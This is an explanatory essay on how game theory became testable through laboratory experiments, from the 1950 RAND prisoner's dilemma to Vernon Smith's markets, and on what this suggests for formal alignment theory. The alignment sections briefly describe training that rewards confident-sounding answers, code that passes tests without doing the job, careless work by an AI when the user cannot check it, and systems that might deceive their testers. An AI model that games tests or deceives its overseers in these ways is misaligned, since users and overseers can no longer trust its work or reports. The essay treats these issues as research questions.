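# How game theory became testable in the laboratory, and what that suggests for formal alignment theory

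## Game theory, experiments and formal alignment theory: the background

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. It became a field in its own right in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. By 1950 researchers had people playing such games for money to test the theory's predictions, and a large experimental branch of economics has developed since. AI alignment is a much younger effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Part of that effort is mathematical, and some of its models are games in the strict sense, with an AI system as one of the players.

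Which features of game theory, and of the experiments on it, made testing possible, and does alignment theory share them? Any answer relies on one historical case, which can suggest what to look for but not show that a second field will take the same course. This case also attracts attention because it went well, and theories that never reached a laboratory leave no comparable record.

### A small game, solved

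In game theory, a game is a situation described by its players, the actions open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to choose. If all the players move once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action.

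Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe a game between an internet provider, which chooses high or low quality of service, and a possible customer, who chooses whether to buy. High quality costs the provider more, and some of that cost arises even if the customer doesn't buy. No contract can verifiably fix the quality, and the customer would rather go without than pay for bad service. The table lists the provider's payoff first.

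| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. To find one, take the cells in turn:

- High quality, buy: the provider gains by switching to low quality (3 instead of 2), so this is not an equilibrium.
- High quality, don't buy: the provider again gains by switching (1 instead of 0), and so does the customer (2 instead of 1).
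- Low quality, buy: the customer gains by not buying (1 instead of 0).
- Low quality, don't buy: the provider would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, and so would the customer. Neither gains, and this is the only equilibrium.

Both players end with 1 when both could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject to include outcomes that none of the agents intended. This game is similar to the prisoner's dilemma, the game used in the 1950 experiment, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Raising only the customer's payoff for not buying a high-quality service, from 1 to 3, would turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma.

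If the provider chooses first and the customer can see the choice, we can solve the game by backward induction, which works from the last move to the first and assumes that whoever makes each later move will choose what is best for them. The customer, who moves last, buys after high quality, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1, but not after low quality, because 1 is better than 0. The provider anticipates this and offers high quality, which gives the provider a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

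The second version has another Nash equilibrium, in which the customer plans never to buy and the provider, expecting this, offers low quality. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because the customer would lose a point by following the plan and turning down a good service already on offer.

The payoffs are the same in both versions. Only the order of moves and the customer's information differ, but the theory's prediction changes from no sale to a sale that suits both sides. Running both versions with real people would test the theory.

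Some games have no equilibrium in definite actions. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with set probabilities. Games with several equilibria are more awkward for an experimenter. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the deer, and also for both to hunt hares. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* observes that the equilibrium concept no longer gives an obvious prediction when there are two or more possible outcomes.

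### What the numbers measure

In the first version of the provider's game, the customer must choose without seeing the quality. Suppose the customer puts the chance of high quality at *p*. Buying then yields 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*, while not buying always yields 1. The customer should buy if *p* is above one half.

This calculation assumes that the payoffs do more than rank the outcomes. Otherwise the customer's 2 could just as well be a 50, which would change the answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed using gambles to get more than a ranking from a person's choices. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. They choose between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability α and milk with probability 1 − α, and α is varied until they have no preference between the two. If that happens at α = 0.7, coffee is worth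 0.7 on a scale where milk is worth 0 and tea is worth 1.

Numbers of this kind are utilities. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

EU = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

If a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the person will always choose the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the scale gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

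A payoff in game theory is a utility in this sense, and need not be an amount of money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a player's payoff is the player's own evaluation of the whole outcome, including any guilt, loyalty or concern for the other side. That makes the theory very general but also hard to test, because an observer can see what people do and earn but not how they value it. For simplicity, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone in their economy was after money. Experimenters later tried to make something like that assumption hold by paying players according to their choices.

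### A science without a laboratory

For most of its history, economics had almost no experiments, and economists gave reasons why it could not have them. Guala's *Experimental economics, history of* traces these reasons to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1836 that economists can neither control the most important variables nor keep background conditions constant while changing one cause at a time. Mill concluded that economists should use introspection and deduction to work out what an idealised economic agent would do.

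The opinion was still common in 1948, when the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin began his report of an experiment by calling it a commonplace that economics could not use laboratory techniques. Real data mix many influences, and nobody can rebuild firms, markets and governments in a room. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes how Chamberlin got round the second difficulty by making a small market of his own instead of copying a real one. He gave each buyer a price below which buying was profitable and each seller a price above which selling was profitable, so he knew the exact demand and supply curves and the price and volume that the theory of competition predicted. In 42 of his 46 markets, more units changed hands than predicted. The profits were hypothetical, though, and by Guala's account nobody at the time, including Chamberlin, attached much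 scientific value to the exercise.

The book credited with changing this was pure theory, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated plainly that their aim did not lie in empirical research. But they did think economics was badly short of facts. They pointed out that Kepler and Newton could not have done their work without several thousand years of systematic astronomical observation, culminating in Tycho Brahe's, and that economics had nothing like it. They advised starting with the simplest cases. The study of free fall, a trivial event, had helped to found mechanics, and they thought economists should likewise master simple exchange before turning to employment or national income.

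Von Neumann and Morgenstern also identified a problem that earlier mathematical economics had missed. Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, controls every variable that affects his welfare apart from things like the weather, which he can treat as chance. A person who trades with others controls only some of the variables. Other people control the rest, and because they are trying to foresee that person's choices, their actions can't be treated as chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this a "disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" and used the theory of games to state it exactly.

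### Why game theory suited the laboratory

Many of the first experimenters were distinguished game theorists, among them Nash, Thomas Schelling, Reinhard Selten and Martin Shubik. The economist Alvin Roth thinks this was no accident. He argues that game theory gave economics a kind of theory that suited experiments, and sometimes required them, because it precisely models both individuals and their surroundings. Utility functions describe the individuals, while the rules of the game specify who may do what, in what order, and with what information.

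This bears on Mill's objection. The table for the provider and the customer describes the entire situation, and an experimenter can set it up in an afternoon. The experiment can use the same rules as the theory, with little else to hold constant. The experimenter therefore controls the rules, which are half of the description, but has less control, if any, over the other half, what the players want.

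The historical record supports Roth's explanation with some qualifications, some of which come from his own account. Chamberlin's experimental markets tested a theory older than 1944. So did the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1931 experiment, which asked people to choose between imaginary bundles of hats, coats and shoes. Economic experiments therefore did not need exact game-theoretic models. But the models seem to have supplied many sharp predictions at once, along with a group of people who cared whether the predictions were right. Guala reports that mathematicians at Princeton in the 1940s and 1950s commonly played out game-theoretic problems for real, mostly to illustrate puzzles and check their intuitions.

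Guala also gives weight to circumstances unrelated to the theory's form, such as heavy American spending on science. Economists were slow to accept experiments. In 1952 a two-month seminar on experiments in decision-making met in Santa Monica, near the RAND Corporation, a research institute sponsored by the US Air Force, but most of the papers in its proceedings were theoretical. The field grew quietly through the 1960s and expanded rapidly only later, as economists lost confidence in some of their other methods. Exactness therefore helps explain why game theory could be tested, but it explains much less about when the economics profession began to care about the tests.

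### Alignment and its formal theories

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Current chatbots and many AI agents run on them. Their behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve the predictions, not from instructions that programmers wrote line by line.

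Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the procedure adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want, but behaviour can score well without being what they want. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, training favours confidence whether or not the answers are right. If a programming task counts as finished when certain tests pass, training can favour code that passes the tests without doing the job. Much of alignment research concerns gaps like these and what a more capable system might do with them.

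Formal alignment theory is the part of this research that uses mathematical models to predict how an AI system with given aims, information and incentives will behave towards the people it is meant to serve. For example, a theorist might model a system that is uncertain what its user wants and derive the conditions under which it will ask before acting. In the proposal called debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge and are rewarded for winning, so the scheme's value depends partly on which strategies are in equilibrium.

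The provider's game, with its numbers unchanged, could also describe an AI system and its user. The AI system, as first player, does a piece of work carefully or carelessly, and the user, as second player, relies on the work or does without it. The game predicts careless work and no reliance if the user cannot check the work, but careful work that the user relies on if the user can inspect it before deciding.

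Some alignment theory looks as exact on paper as game theory did, but its payoffs are harder to specify. Economists can estimate a firm's payoffs from costs and prices, and an experimenter can set a volunteer's payoffs by paying them. For a language model, it is unclear what the payoff of 3 for careless work that the user accepts would refer to. It might be the reward used in training, points promised in the instructions, or nothing that affects the model's behaviour at all. Training a system on a score does not guarantee that it will choose actions to maximise that score. The rules of the game are also hard to specify, since a deployed system may be able to take actions that no modeller listed.

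### Whether alignment can wait for evidence

Researchers disagree about how much experiments can do for alignment. Some hold that fields have rarely got far without a steady supply of new evidence. A long argument has too many possible next steps to explore at each stage, and without observations to correct it, a small early error carries through to the end. Rival schools can then argue for generations without settling anything. Working technology has often come well before the theory that explains it. Steam engines, for example, were pumping water about a century before anyone could explain the limits on their efficiency. On this view, alignment researchers should deliberately produce and study deception and similar faults in models too weak to do harm.

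The opposing worry is that the systems of most concern cannot be safely experimented on in advance. If a system could deceive its testers, or do irreparable damage the first time it misbehaved, researchers could not rely on trial and error and would need a solution beforehand. Weaker systems may be poor guides, because they may lack the abilities that make stronger ones dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether findings on weak systems apply to strong ones, and argument alone seems unlikely to settle that.

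The history of game theory does not clearly support either side. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on the need for facts, but built their theory on little more than everyday experience of how people behave. They also noted that exact measurements of heat had come out of the mathematical theory of heat. Their own theory similarly gave experimenters definite quantities to look for. The first game experiments followed within six years, and their players could do no serious harm by choosing badly.

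## Choosing a game in which the theory makes a clear prediction

In some games, such as the stag hunt, game theory allows several outcomes, so a wide range of behaviour would be consistent with it. In others, it predicts what most people would have guessed anyway. A good game for testing the theory has a single predicted outcome and some feature that might lead people to do something else.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

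Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two mathematicians at RAND, tried such a game in January 1950. Two people played it 100 times in a row. In each round one player, Row, chose row 1 or row 2 of the table below, while the other, Column, chose column 1 or column 2. They could communicate only through these choices. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
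| **Row 2** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Suppose the two play only once. If Column chooses column 1, Row gets 0 from row 2 and loses 1 cent from row 1. If Column chooses column 2, Row gets 1 cent from row 2 and only ½ from row 1. Row 2 is therefore better whatever Column does. Column 1 is likewise always better for Column, who gets 2 instead of 1 against row 1, and ½ instead of −1 against row 2. Row 2 with column 1 is the only equilibrium, but both players would earn more from row 1 with column 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which row 1 and column 2 are the cooperative choices. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its name, from a story about two prisoners that he made up after seeing it on Dresher's blackboard.

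When the game lasts 100 rounds, no rounds follow round 100, so both players should defect in it, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to round 1. Defecting throughout is no longer the best plan against every possible partner. If Column will cooperate for as long as Row does, Row earns more by cooperating than by defecting throughout. But the predicted outcome is still unique. Luce and Raiffa (1957) explain in *Games and Decisions* that the long game has many equilibrium strategies, which differ only in how a player would respond to moves that never occur, and that every equilibrium leads to defection in all 100 rounds.

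The predicted earnings are 100 × 0 for Row and 100 × ½ cent for Column. Roth sets them beside the earnings from steady cooperation and those of one pair whose play Flood reported in detail:

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in every round | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Cooperation in every round | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Observed | $0.40 | $0.65 |

We can also calculate from these totals how often both players cooperated. Three times Row's payoff in a round, plus twice Column's, minus 1, equals 2½ if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. Summed over the 100 rounds, this is 3 × 40 + 2 × 65 − 100 = 150, so both players cooperated in exactly 60 rounds, although the equilibrium prediction was zero.

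Dresher and Flood had expected the game to be a hard test of the theory, because both players earn much less when they both follow it. They concluded that people do not generally choose equilibrium strategies, and suggested that a cooperative principle of splitting the difference would explain games of this kind better. Flood's 1958 report, *Some Experimental Games*, applies the principle to bargains such as the sale of a used car, where it gives an exact price. Its implications are less clear for 100 rounds in which the players choose without communicating, so it was a rather loose alternative to the equilibrium prediction.

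One pair of players is very little evidence, and Flood acknowledged the experiment's limitations at the start of the report. According to Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008), the players were the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams of RAND, who wrote down comments between rounds. They were probably among the people most likely to work out the equilibrium.

### Nash's objection

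Dresher and Flood showed the results to John Nash, whose equilibrium they had been testing. Nash replied that the experiment was a flawed test of the theory because the players were really playing one large game with many moves, in which each could react to the other's earlier moves. He agreed that the only exact equilibrium outcome was still for both to defect throughout. But he pointed to another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and called these "very nearly at equilibrium".

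The payoff table shows how close these strategies are to an equilibrium. If both players follow them, Row earns 50 cents and Column earns a dollar. By changing strategy alone, Row can gain at most half a cent and Column at most one cent, in each case by defecting in the last round. Nash added that the strategies could be an exact equilibrium if the game had no known end.

Nash also doubted that anyone could reason properly through 100 steps of backward induction. He expected players to behave roughly as if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and perhaps a few earlier attempts to test the opponent. In a story by Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), the game went much like that. One player tried to cooperate, Alchian was slow to respond but eventually did, and cooperation broke down just before the end. The story is second-hand, though, and Nash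 had already seen the results when he commented on them. His account did not fit them perfectly either. He was struck by how much money the players had failed to collect, and wrote that one "would have thought them more rational".

Nash then proposed a different experiment, in which players would change partners from trial to trial and nobody would learn the others' choices until all the trials were over. No choice could then reward or punish an earlier one. He predicted that the results would be quite different.

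Dresher and Flood printed Nash's comments in full but wrote that they would not change their interpretation. They were right that the players did not do what the only equilibrium of the long game required, and Nash did not dispute this. But there are at least two possible reasons: people may not defect in prisoner's dilemmas even when defecting is clearly in their interest, or they may not carry out an induction of 100 steps. Unlike the 1950 experiment, Nash's design could have distinguished between these explanations.

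Luce and Raiffa later turned the disagreement into a pair of predictions. They thought that intelligent players would defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, even after a full discussion of the theory, but that most would not defect throughout a game of 100 rounds. They said they would not do so themselves. If a player expects the partner to cooperate until some late round and then defect, the best reply is to cooperate too, but defect one round earlier. The right round depends on a guess about the partner, and Luce and Raiffa put their own somewhere in the nineties. They admitted that some people they knew, "brilliant in other ways", insisted that they would defect from the start. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the conflicting results of early follow-up experiments to differences in technique.

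### Restricting the bargaining

In the summer of 1952 the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored the Santa Monica seminar, titled "The Design of Experiments in Decision Processes". According to Guala's *Experimental economics, history of*, several people who became important in the field first encountered the idea of economic experiments there. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave a fairly sober review of the book that came out of the seminar, judging that in the theory of decision-making "the easy plums have all been plucked" (Suppes 1955, *Review of Decision Processes*).

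One of its nineteen articles, by the mathematicians Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering, reported experiments on games with several players. In such games, players can form a coalition, agreeing to act together and share what they win. If they can talk freely, they may make any offer, threat or promise in any order, so nobody can list all their possible strategies. Dresher and Flood did not have this difficulty.

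Kalisch and his colleagues dealt with this in some of their games by restricting the bargaining. They concealed who each player's opponents were and allowed only bids, acceptances, refusals and counter-bids, in very limited numbers. They wrote that because a theory of unlimited negotiation was still so difficult, it seemed desirable to formalise the procedure until "a meaningful theory can be constructed". Because they changed the situation to suit the theory, the results may reveal little about ordinary bargaining, where people talk freely.

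Other games in the study show what happens without such restrictions. Eight people played a set of four-player games, with a different grouping each time. The experimenters told them how much every possible coalition would receive and gave them ten minutes to form coalitions and agree on shares. An umpire recorded and enforced formal agreements, and players took home money in proportion to their winnings. The first members of a coalition tended to split evenly, because getting into one seemed more urgent than arguing over terms. Talkative players did well at joining coalitions, and it mattered who shouted first when the umpire said "go". In a seven-player game, people formed coalitions only with their neighbours at the table.

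Von Neumann and Morgenstern had a theory of such games, but Kalisch and his colleagues could not tell whether the results agreed with it, partly because "it is not quite clear what the theory asserts". On one interpretation, its solutions describe a stable social arrangement that might emerge only after the same people had played the same game many times. If so, no result from a few ten-minute sessions could clearly contradict the theory.

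Another part of the theory was much more definite. Giving or charging each player a fixed sum, whatever coalitions form, changes the players' totals but not what they can gain by bargaining. The theory therefore treats the game as the same with or without these sums. The experimenters tested this with a symmetric game in which any two players could secure half the winnings and any three could take everything. The symmetry was visible in one version and hidden by fixed sums in the other.

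Luce and Raiffa list the outcomes with the fixed sums removed. Four of the eight runs in the open version ended with exactly a quarter for each player, while none in the disguised version did. Luce and Raiffa hesitated to call the difference real, given so few runs and the same small group of people, but they thought the way a game is presented probably affects how people play it. They also objected that ten minutes was too short for players to think the game through, as the theory assumes they do, and that bargaining by telephone or in writing could have eliminated the influence of seating.

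Kalisch and his colleagues found mixed support for the theories they examined and gave experimenters two pieces of advice. The first was to avoid keeping the same players together, because players tend to treat a series of games as one more complicated game. Nash made the same complaint about the 1950 experiment, and it follows directly from the theory. The second was to prefer asymmetric games, which have "no obviously fair method" of settling matters without competition, because they had seen people split things equally. Roth takes this to mean that fairness can sometimes outweigh the money, in which case the players are no longer playing the game the experimenter designed.

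The experience seems to have left Milnor, one of the four, particularly disillusioned, according to a passage from Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015). He lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction and thought their strong assumptions about rationality were fatal. That was a large conclusion to draw from such a rough experiment. Later experimenters found the advice on design more useful.

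### Fairness or prominence

The economist Thomas Schelling had a different explanation for equal splits. In 1957 he published an informal sample of people's answers to some hypothetical questions. In one, two people must divide $100 without communicating. Each writes down a claim. If the claims total $100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The equilibrium concept barely narrows the prediction here, because every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, and there are 10,001 such pairs in whole cents. Yet 36 of the 40 respondents claimed $50. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that people in such situations look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out, so that each can expect the other to expect it. But an even split may also seem fair, or appear to reflect equal bargaining power. Schelling remarked that it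 is plausible "for too many reasons", so we cannot tell from the $100 question which of them led respondents to choose it.

In another of his questions, three people each have one of the letters A, B and C, and each writes the three letters in some order. If all three lists match, the person whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Fairness doesn't favor any order, because every order gives unequal prizes. Self-interest doesn't lead them to the same order either, because each person wants their own letter to come first. Only ABC stands out, because it is in alphabetical order.

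Nine of the 12 people holding A wrote ABC, as did 10 of the 12 holding B and 14 of the 16 holding C, although alphabetical order gave C the smallest prize. At these rates, three people, one drawn at random from each group, would all write ABC about 55% of the time. If they picked orders at random, all three lists would match about 3% of the time.

This is good evidence that prominence can coordinate people when fairness cannot. It does not show that fairness played no part in the $100 question, and Roth notes that an equal split might be prominent because it is fair. Schelling also tried a version in which two people had to share a $25 tax bill, again without communicating, and the question mentioned that their incomes were $100 and $150. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15, although the problem has the same structure as dividing a sum of money. When Schelling added details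 about family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split. He thought the extra details had obscured the signal from the incomes.

The samples were small and no money was at stake, but the results raised a practical problem for experimenters, because names, labels and background details can change what people do even though they are not in the payoff table. If the three players had been given colours instead of letters, alphabetical order would not have helped them. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker later included Schelling's idea among the explanations they compared in their bargaining experiments.

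### When a prediction counts

A prediction is a stronger test of a theory when the theorist derives it before seeing the data. Duncan Luce's theory of coalitions required the theorist to specify which changes of coalition the players would consider. One rule let a coalition try to recruit anyone, but the coalitions it predicted hardly ever appeared in the four-player games. The experimenters' description of the bargaining suggested another rule, under which a coalition could recruit only people who did not yet belong to one. With that rule, the theory agreed with 18 of the 21 runs that Luce and Raiffa counted as real tests. The fit is impressive, but the rule came from a description of the same games. The equilibrium prediction for the 1950 experiment followed from the payoff table, so the theorist had nothing to adjust after seeing the results.

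A prediction must also be unambiguous given what the players know. The psychologist William Estes reported experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two lights would flash. If one light flashes 70% of the time, at random, always guessing that light is right 70% of the time. People tended instead to guess each light about as often as it flashed, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But nobody had told them whether the flashes were random, so searching for a pattern might have been sensible. Suppes objected that Estes had not worked out the best behaviour for someone with only that information.

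Even a careful experiment may not test a theory if nobody has worked out what the theory predicts for it. In another article from the Santa Monica seminar, Paul Hoffman, Leon Festinger and Douglas Lawrence found that players tended to shut out anyone who began with an advantage, more so when they regarded that person as a peer. Suppes thought the experiment was well designed and its findings were interesting, but noted that it made no serious use of the theory of coalitions.

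An experiment is easier to interpret when it compares rival predictions, because it can show whether another theory would have done better where the equilibrium prediction fails, and whether every theory would have predicted the same result where it succeeds. Martin Shubik's 1962 paper, *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules*, compared four definitions of a solution in six simple games, which a class of Yale seniors then played. The results gave some support to the equilibrium in which each player acts independently, the kind that had predicted poorly in 1950.

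## Controlling what the players want

A payoff table is a good guide to behaviour only if its payoffs match what the players want. In the early game experiments, many players seem to have wanted something else as well, such as an equal split. Over the next three decades economists gained more control over players' aims, mainly by paying people according to their choices.

### The objection to imaginary hats

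Thurstone's 1931 experiment with hats, coats and shoes involved no payment. He wanted to map a person's indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles of goods that the person likes equally well. He asked each subject a long series of questions, such as whether they would rather have 8 hats and 8 shoes or 6 hats and 9 shoes. He reported one subject's answers in detail. He used that person's choices between hats and shoes, and between hats and coats, to estimate how the person traded one good against another. He then derived a curve for shoes and coats, which fitted the subject's answers about those goods fairly closely.

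The statistician W. Allen Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman rejected this apparently successful prediction in 1942. They argued that nobody in such an artificial situation could know what they would choose in a real one. A subject would therefore, in good faith, make the answers systematic and produce "plausible but spurious results". They said a satisfactory experiment needed "actual reactions to actual stimuli". If they were right, Thurstone's good fit is poor evidence, because someone who decides that a coat is worth three hats, and sticks to it, will give consistent answers about all three goods whether or not they would shop that way.

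Two experiments published in 1951 tried to meet this challenge. In one, Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart offered people breakfasts with different numbers of eggs and strips of bacon, and required them to eat everything they chose. Roth points out that this realism limited the data. Each person made a single choice, repeated a month later, so Rousseas and Hart had to construct their curves by combining the choices of different people with similar tastes.

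The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee used small gambles for real money instead, which let them give the same person many choices. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, finds that Wallis and Friedman's criticism influenced their design. Friedman also gave advice by letter. In one letter Mosteller considered telling the subjects "Try to make as much money as you can", but thought the phrase had drawbacks. He didn't explain them in that passage, but one was probably that the phrase would tell subjects what to want, when the experiment was meant to measure what they already wanted.

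### Induced value

Unlike Mosteller, an experimenter who wants to test a theory of markets or games tries to give people known preferences, so that the theory makes a definite prediction. An induced value is a preference that the experimenter gives a player by tying reward to outcomes. A home-grown preference is one that the player brings to the experiment, such as a dislike of unfair splits.

The economist Vernon Smith worked out the theory of induced value in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967 and published it in a short article, *Experimental economics* (1976). Suppose people trade units of a commodity that has no use and no name. The experimenter promises to pay one buyer $10 for the first unit the buyer buys, $8 for the second and $6 for the third. If the market price is $7, the buyer makes $3 on the first unit and $1 on the second but would lose $1 on the third, so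 the buyer should buy two.

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general argument. Let *R*(*q*) be the total that the experimenter pays for *q* units, and *p* the price of each unit. The buyer earns *R*(*q*) − *pq*, and the utility of those earnings is *U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*). At the best quantity a small change in *q* makes no difference to utility, so

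*U*′ × (*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = 0

If the buyer always prefers more money to less, *U*′ is positive and we can divide by it, which leaves *R*′(*q*) = *p*. The buyer should keep buying until the payment for one more unit equals its price. This condition doesn't contain the utility function, so the experimenter doesn't need to know whether the buyer is rich or poor, or how much an extra dollar means to them. Smith saw nothing artificial in the arrangement, since a share in Chrysler is also valuable only because it gives its owner a claim to something else.

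The argument depends on several conditions. Smith put them into their standard form in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), and the economist P.J. Healy gives short examples of each in the 2026 lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*.

Nonsatiation means that people prefer more of the reward to less, all else equal. Cash usually satisfies this condition, but food might not, because people get full.

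Saliency means that the reward depends on what players do, in a way they know and understand. Paying people is therefore not enough to induce a value. A flat fee for turning up, for example, isn't salient, because players get it whatever they choose.

Dominance means the reward outweighs the other advantages and drawbacks of acting, such as the effort of calculating or the boredom of a long session. A trader who could make one more cent by haggling for another five minutes may reasonably stop. Experimenters deal with this by raising the stakes, simplifying the task or paying a small commission on every trade.

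Privacy means that players know only their own payoffs. They can't tell how well the others are doing, so they have little basis for acting on envy, generosity or the wish to come first.

These four conditions give the experimenter control over preferences. Smith's fifth condition, parallelism, is that behaviour found in the laboratory also occurs elsewhere under similar conditions. An experimenter can test a theory without assuming parallelism, because a general theory ought to hold in a laboratory too. When critics called experiments unrealistic, Smith asked whether the theory included the feature they said was missing. If it didn't, the criticism applied to the theory as much as to the experiment.

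Privacy suits markets better than it suits many games. In the game between the internet provider and the customer, the provider must know the customer's payoffs to reason by backward induction, so hiding them would change the game. Most tests of backward induction must therefore give up privacy, and with it some protection against home-grown preferences, such as those that lead people to turn down money rather than accept an unfair offer.

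### A market with a known answer

Suppose four buyers value one unit of a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers can supply one unit each at costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. A buyer earns the value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the cost. The total gain from a trade is therefore the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price only divides that gain between them.

At any single price between 6 and 7, exactly two buyers want to buy (those with values of 10 and 8) and exactly two sellers want to sell (those with costs of 3 and 5). The theory of competition predicts this outcome, and it also yields the largest possible total gain. But people who strike separate bargains can make more trades than this:

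| Trades | Pairs (value with cost) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 with 3, 8 with 5 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Three | 10 with 7, 8 with 5, 6 with 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Four | 10 with 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, 4 with 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The third trade brings in a buyer who values the good at 6 and a seller who needs 7 to supply it, so the total falls by 1. But nobody makes a loss, and each pair has a good reason to trade.

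This helps explain why volume exceeded the prediction in 42 of Chamberlin's 46 classroom markets and never fell below it. His students walked around the room and haggled in pairs, and every bargain was final. In such a market, the buyer with a value of 6 might meet the seller with a cost of 3 and agree on a price of 4.50. Both would be pleased, because neither would know that another buyer would pay up to 10.

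The example does not explain why Chamberlin's average prices were below the prediction in 39 of the 46 markets. If each of the three pairs splits its gain equally, the prices are 8.50, 6.50 and 4.50, and their average is in the middle of the predicted range. Chamberlin warned that some of the regularities he found might depend on the shapes of the supply and demand curves.

Roth notes that the experiment also corrected a mistake in Chamberlin's 1933 book, which said that buyers and sellers who would trade in equilibrium would always trade, even in a market out of equilibrium. Suppose the buyer with a value of 4 buys from the seller with a cost of 3, the buyer with a value of 6 from the seller with a cost of 5, and the buyer with a value of 10 from the seller with a cost of 7. The only seller left has a cost of 9, so the buyer with a value of 8, who would trade in equilibrium, can't trade.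 The total gain is 5, half of what was available.

Chamberlin concluded that the theory of competition was a poor guide to such markets. Half a century later, Smith objected in *Reflections Human Action After 50 Years* (1999) that the experiments had not shown that markets fail to produce substantial gains. The three-trade example supports his objection, because the traders still capture nine tenths of the possible gain even though the prices and volume are wrong.

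### Smith's two changes

Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's experiment as a graduate student at Harvard, where the students thought it rather silly. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) reprints Smith's account of lying awake one night in 1955 and thinking about it again. He decided that running an experiment was a good idea but that Chamberlin had chosen the wrong market. He reasoned that anyone trying to show that competitive equilibrium was unattainable should test it in a favourable setting, where a failure would be a powerful result.

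He made two main changes. Buyers and sellers called out their bids and offers to the whole room, as traders did on stock exchanges, and anyone could accept them. When trading stopped, he reopened the market for another "day" with the same values and costs, so people could use what they had learned.

He ran the first of these markets the following January and described the outcome as a "shock". Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reports ten main experiments. These are the average prices, in dollars, from five of them:

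| Test | Predicted price | Average price in successive periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80, 1.86, 2.02, 2.03, 2.03 |
| 2 | 3.425 | 3.47, 3.43, 3.42 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 3.53, 3.37, 3.32, 3.32 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 3.12, 3.13, 3.11, 3.12 |
| 6 | 10.75 | 5.29, 7.17, 9.06, 10.90 |

An average can be right while individual prices are far apart, so Smith also measured how widely prices scattered around the prediction, as a percentage of the predicted price. The scatter fell from 11.8% to 3.5% in test 1 and from 9.9% to 2.2% in test 2. Volumes were close too. The theory predicted six trades per period in test 1, and the students made five, five, five, seven and six. The cards allowed prices anywhere from $0.75 to $3.25, so prices could have landed far from the prediction.

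In eight of the ten experiments, prices tended strongly towards the predicted price. In test 8, one of the exceptions, only sellers could call out prices at first. Five buyers paid well above the predicted $2.25 in the opening period, then saw later buyers pay much less. They refused high offers from then on, and the average price fell to $2.12. When Smith let buyers bid as well, the averages were $2.23 and $2.29.

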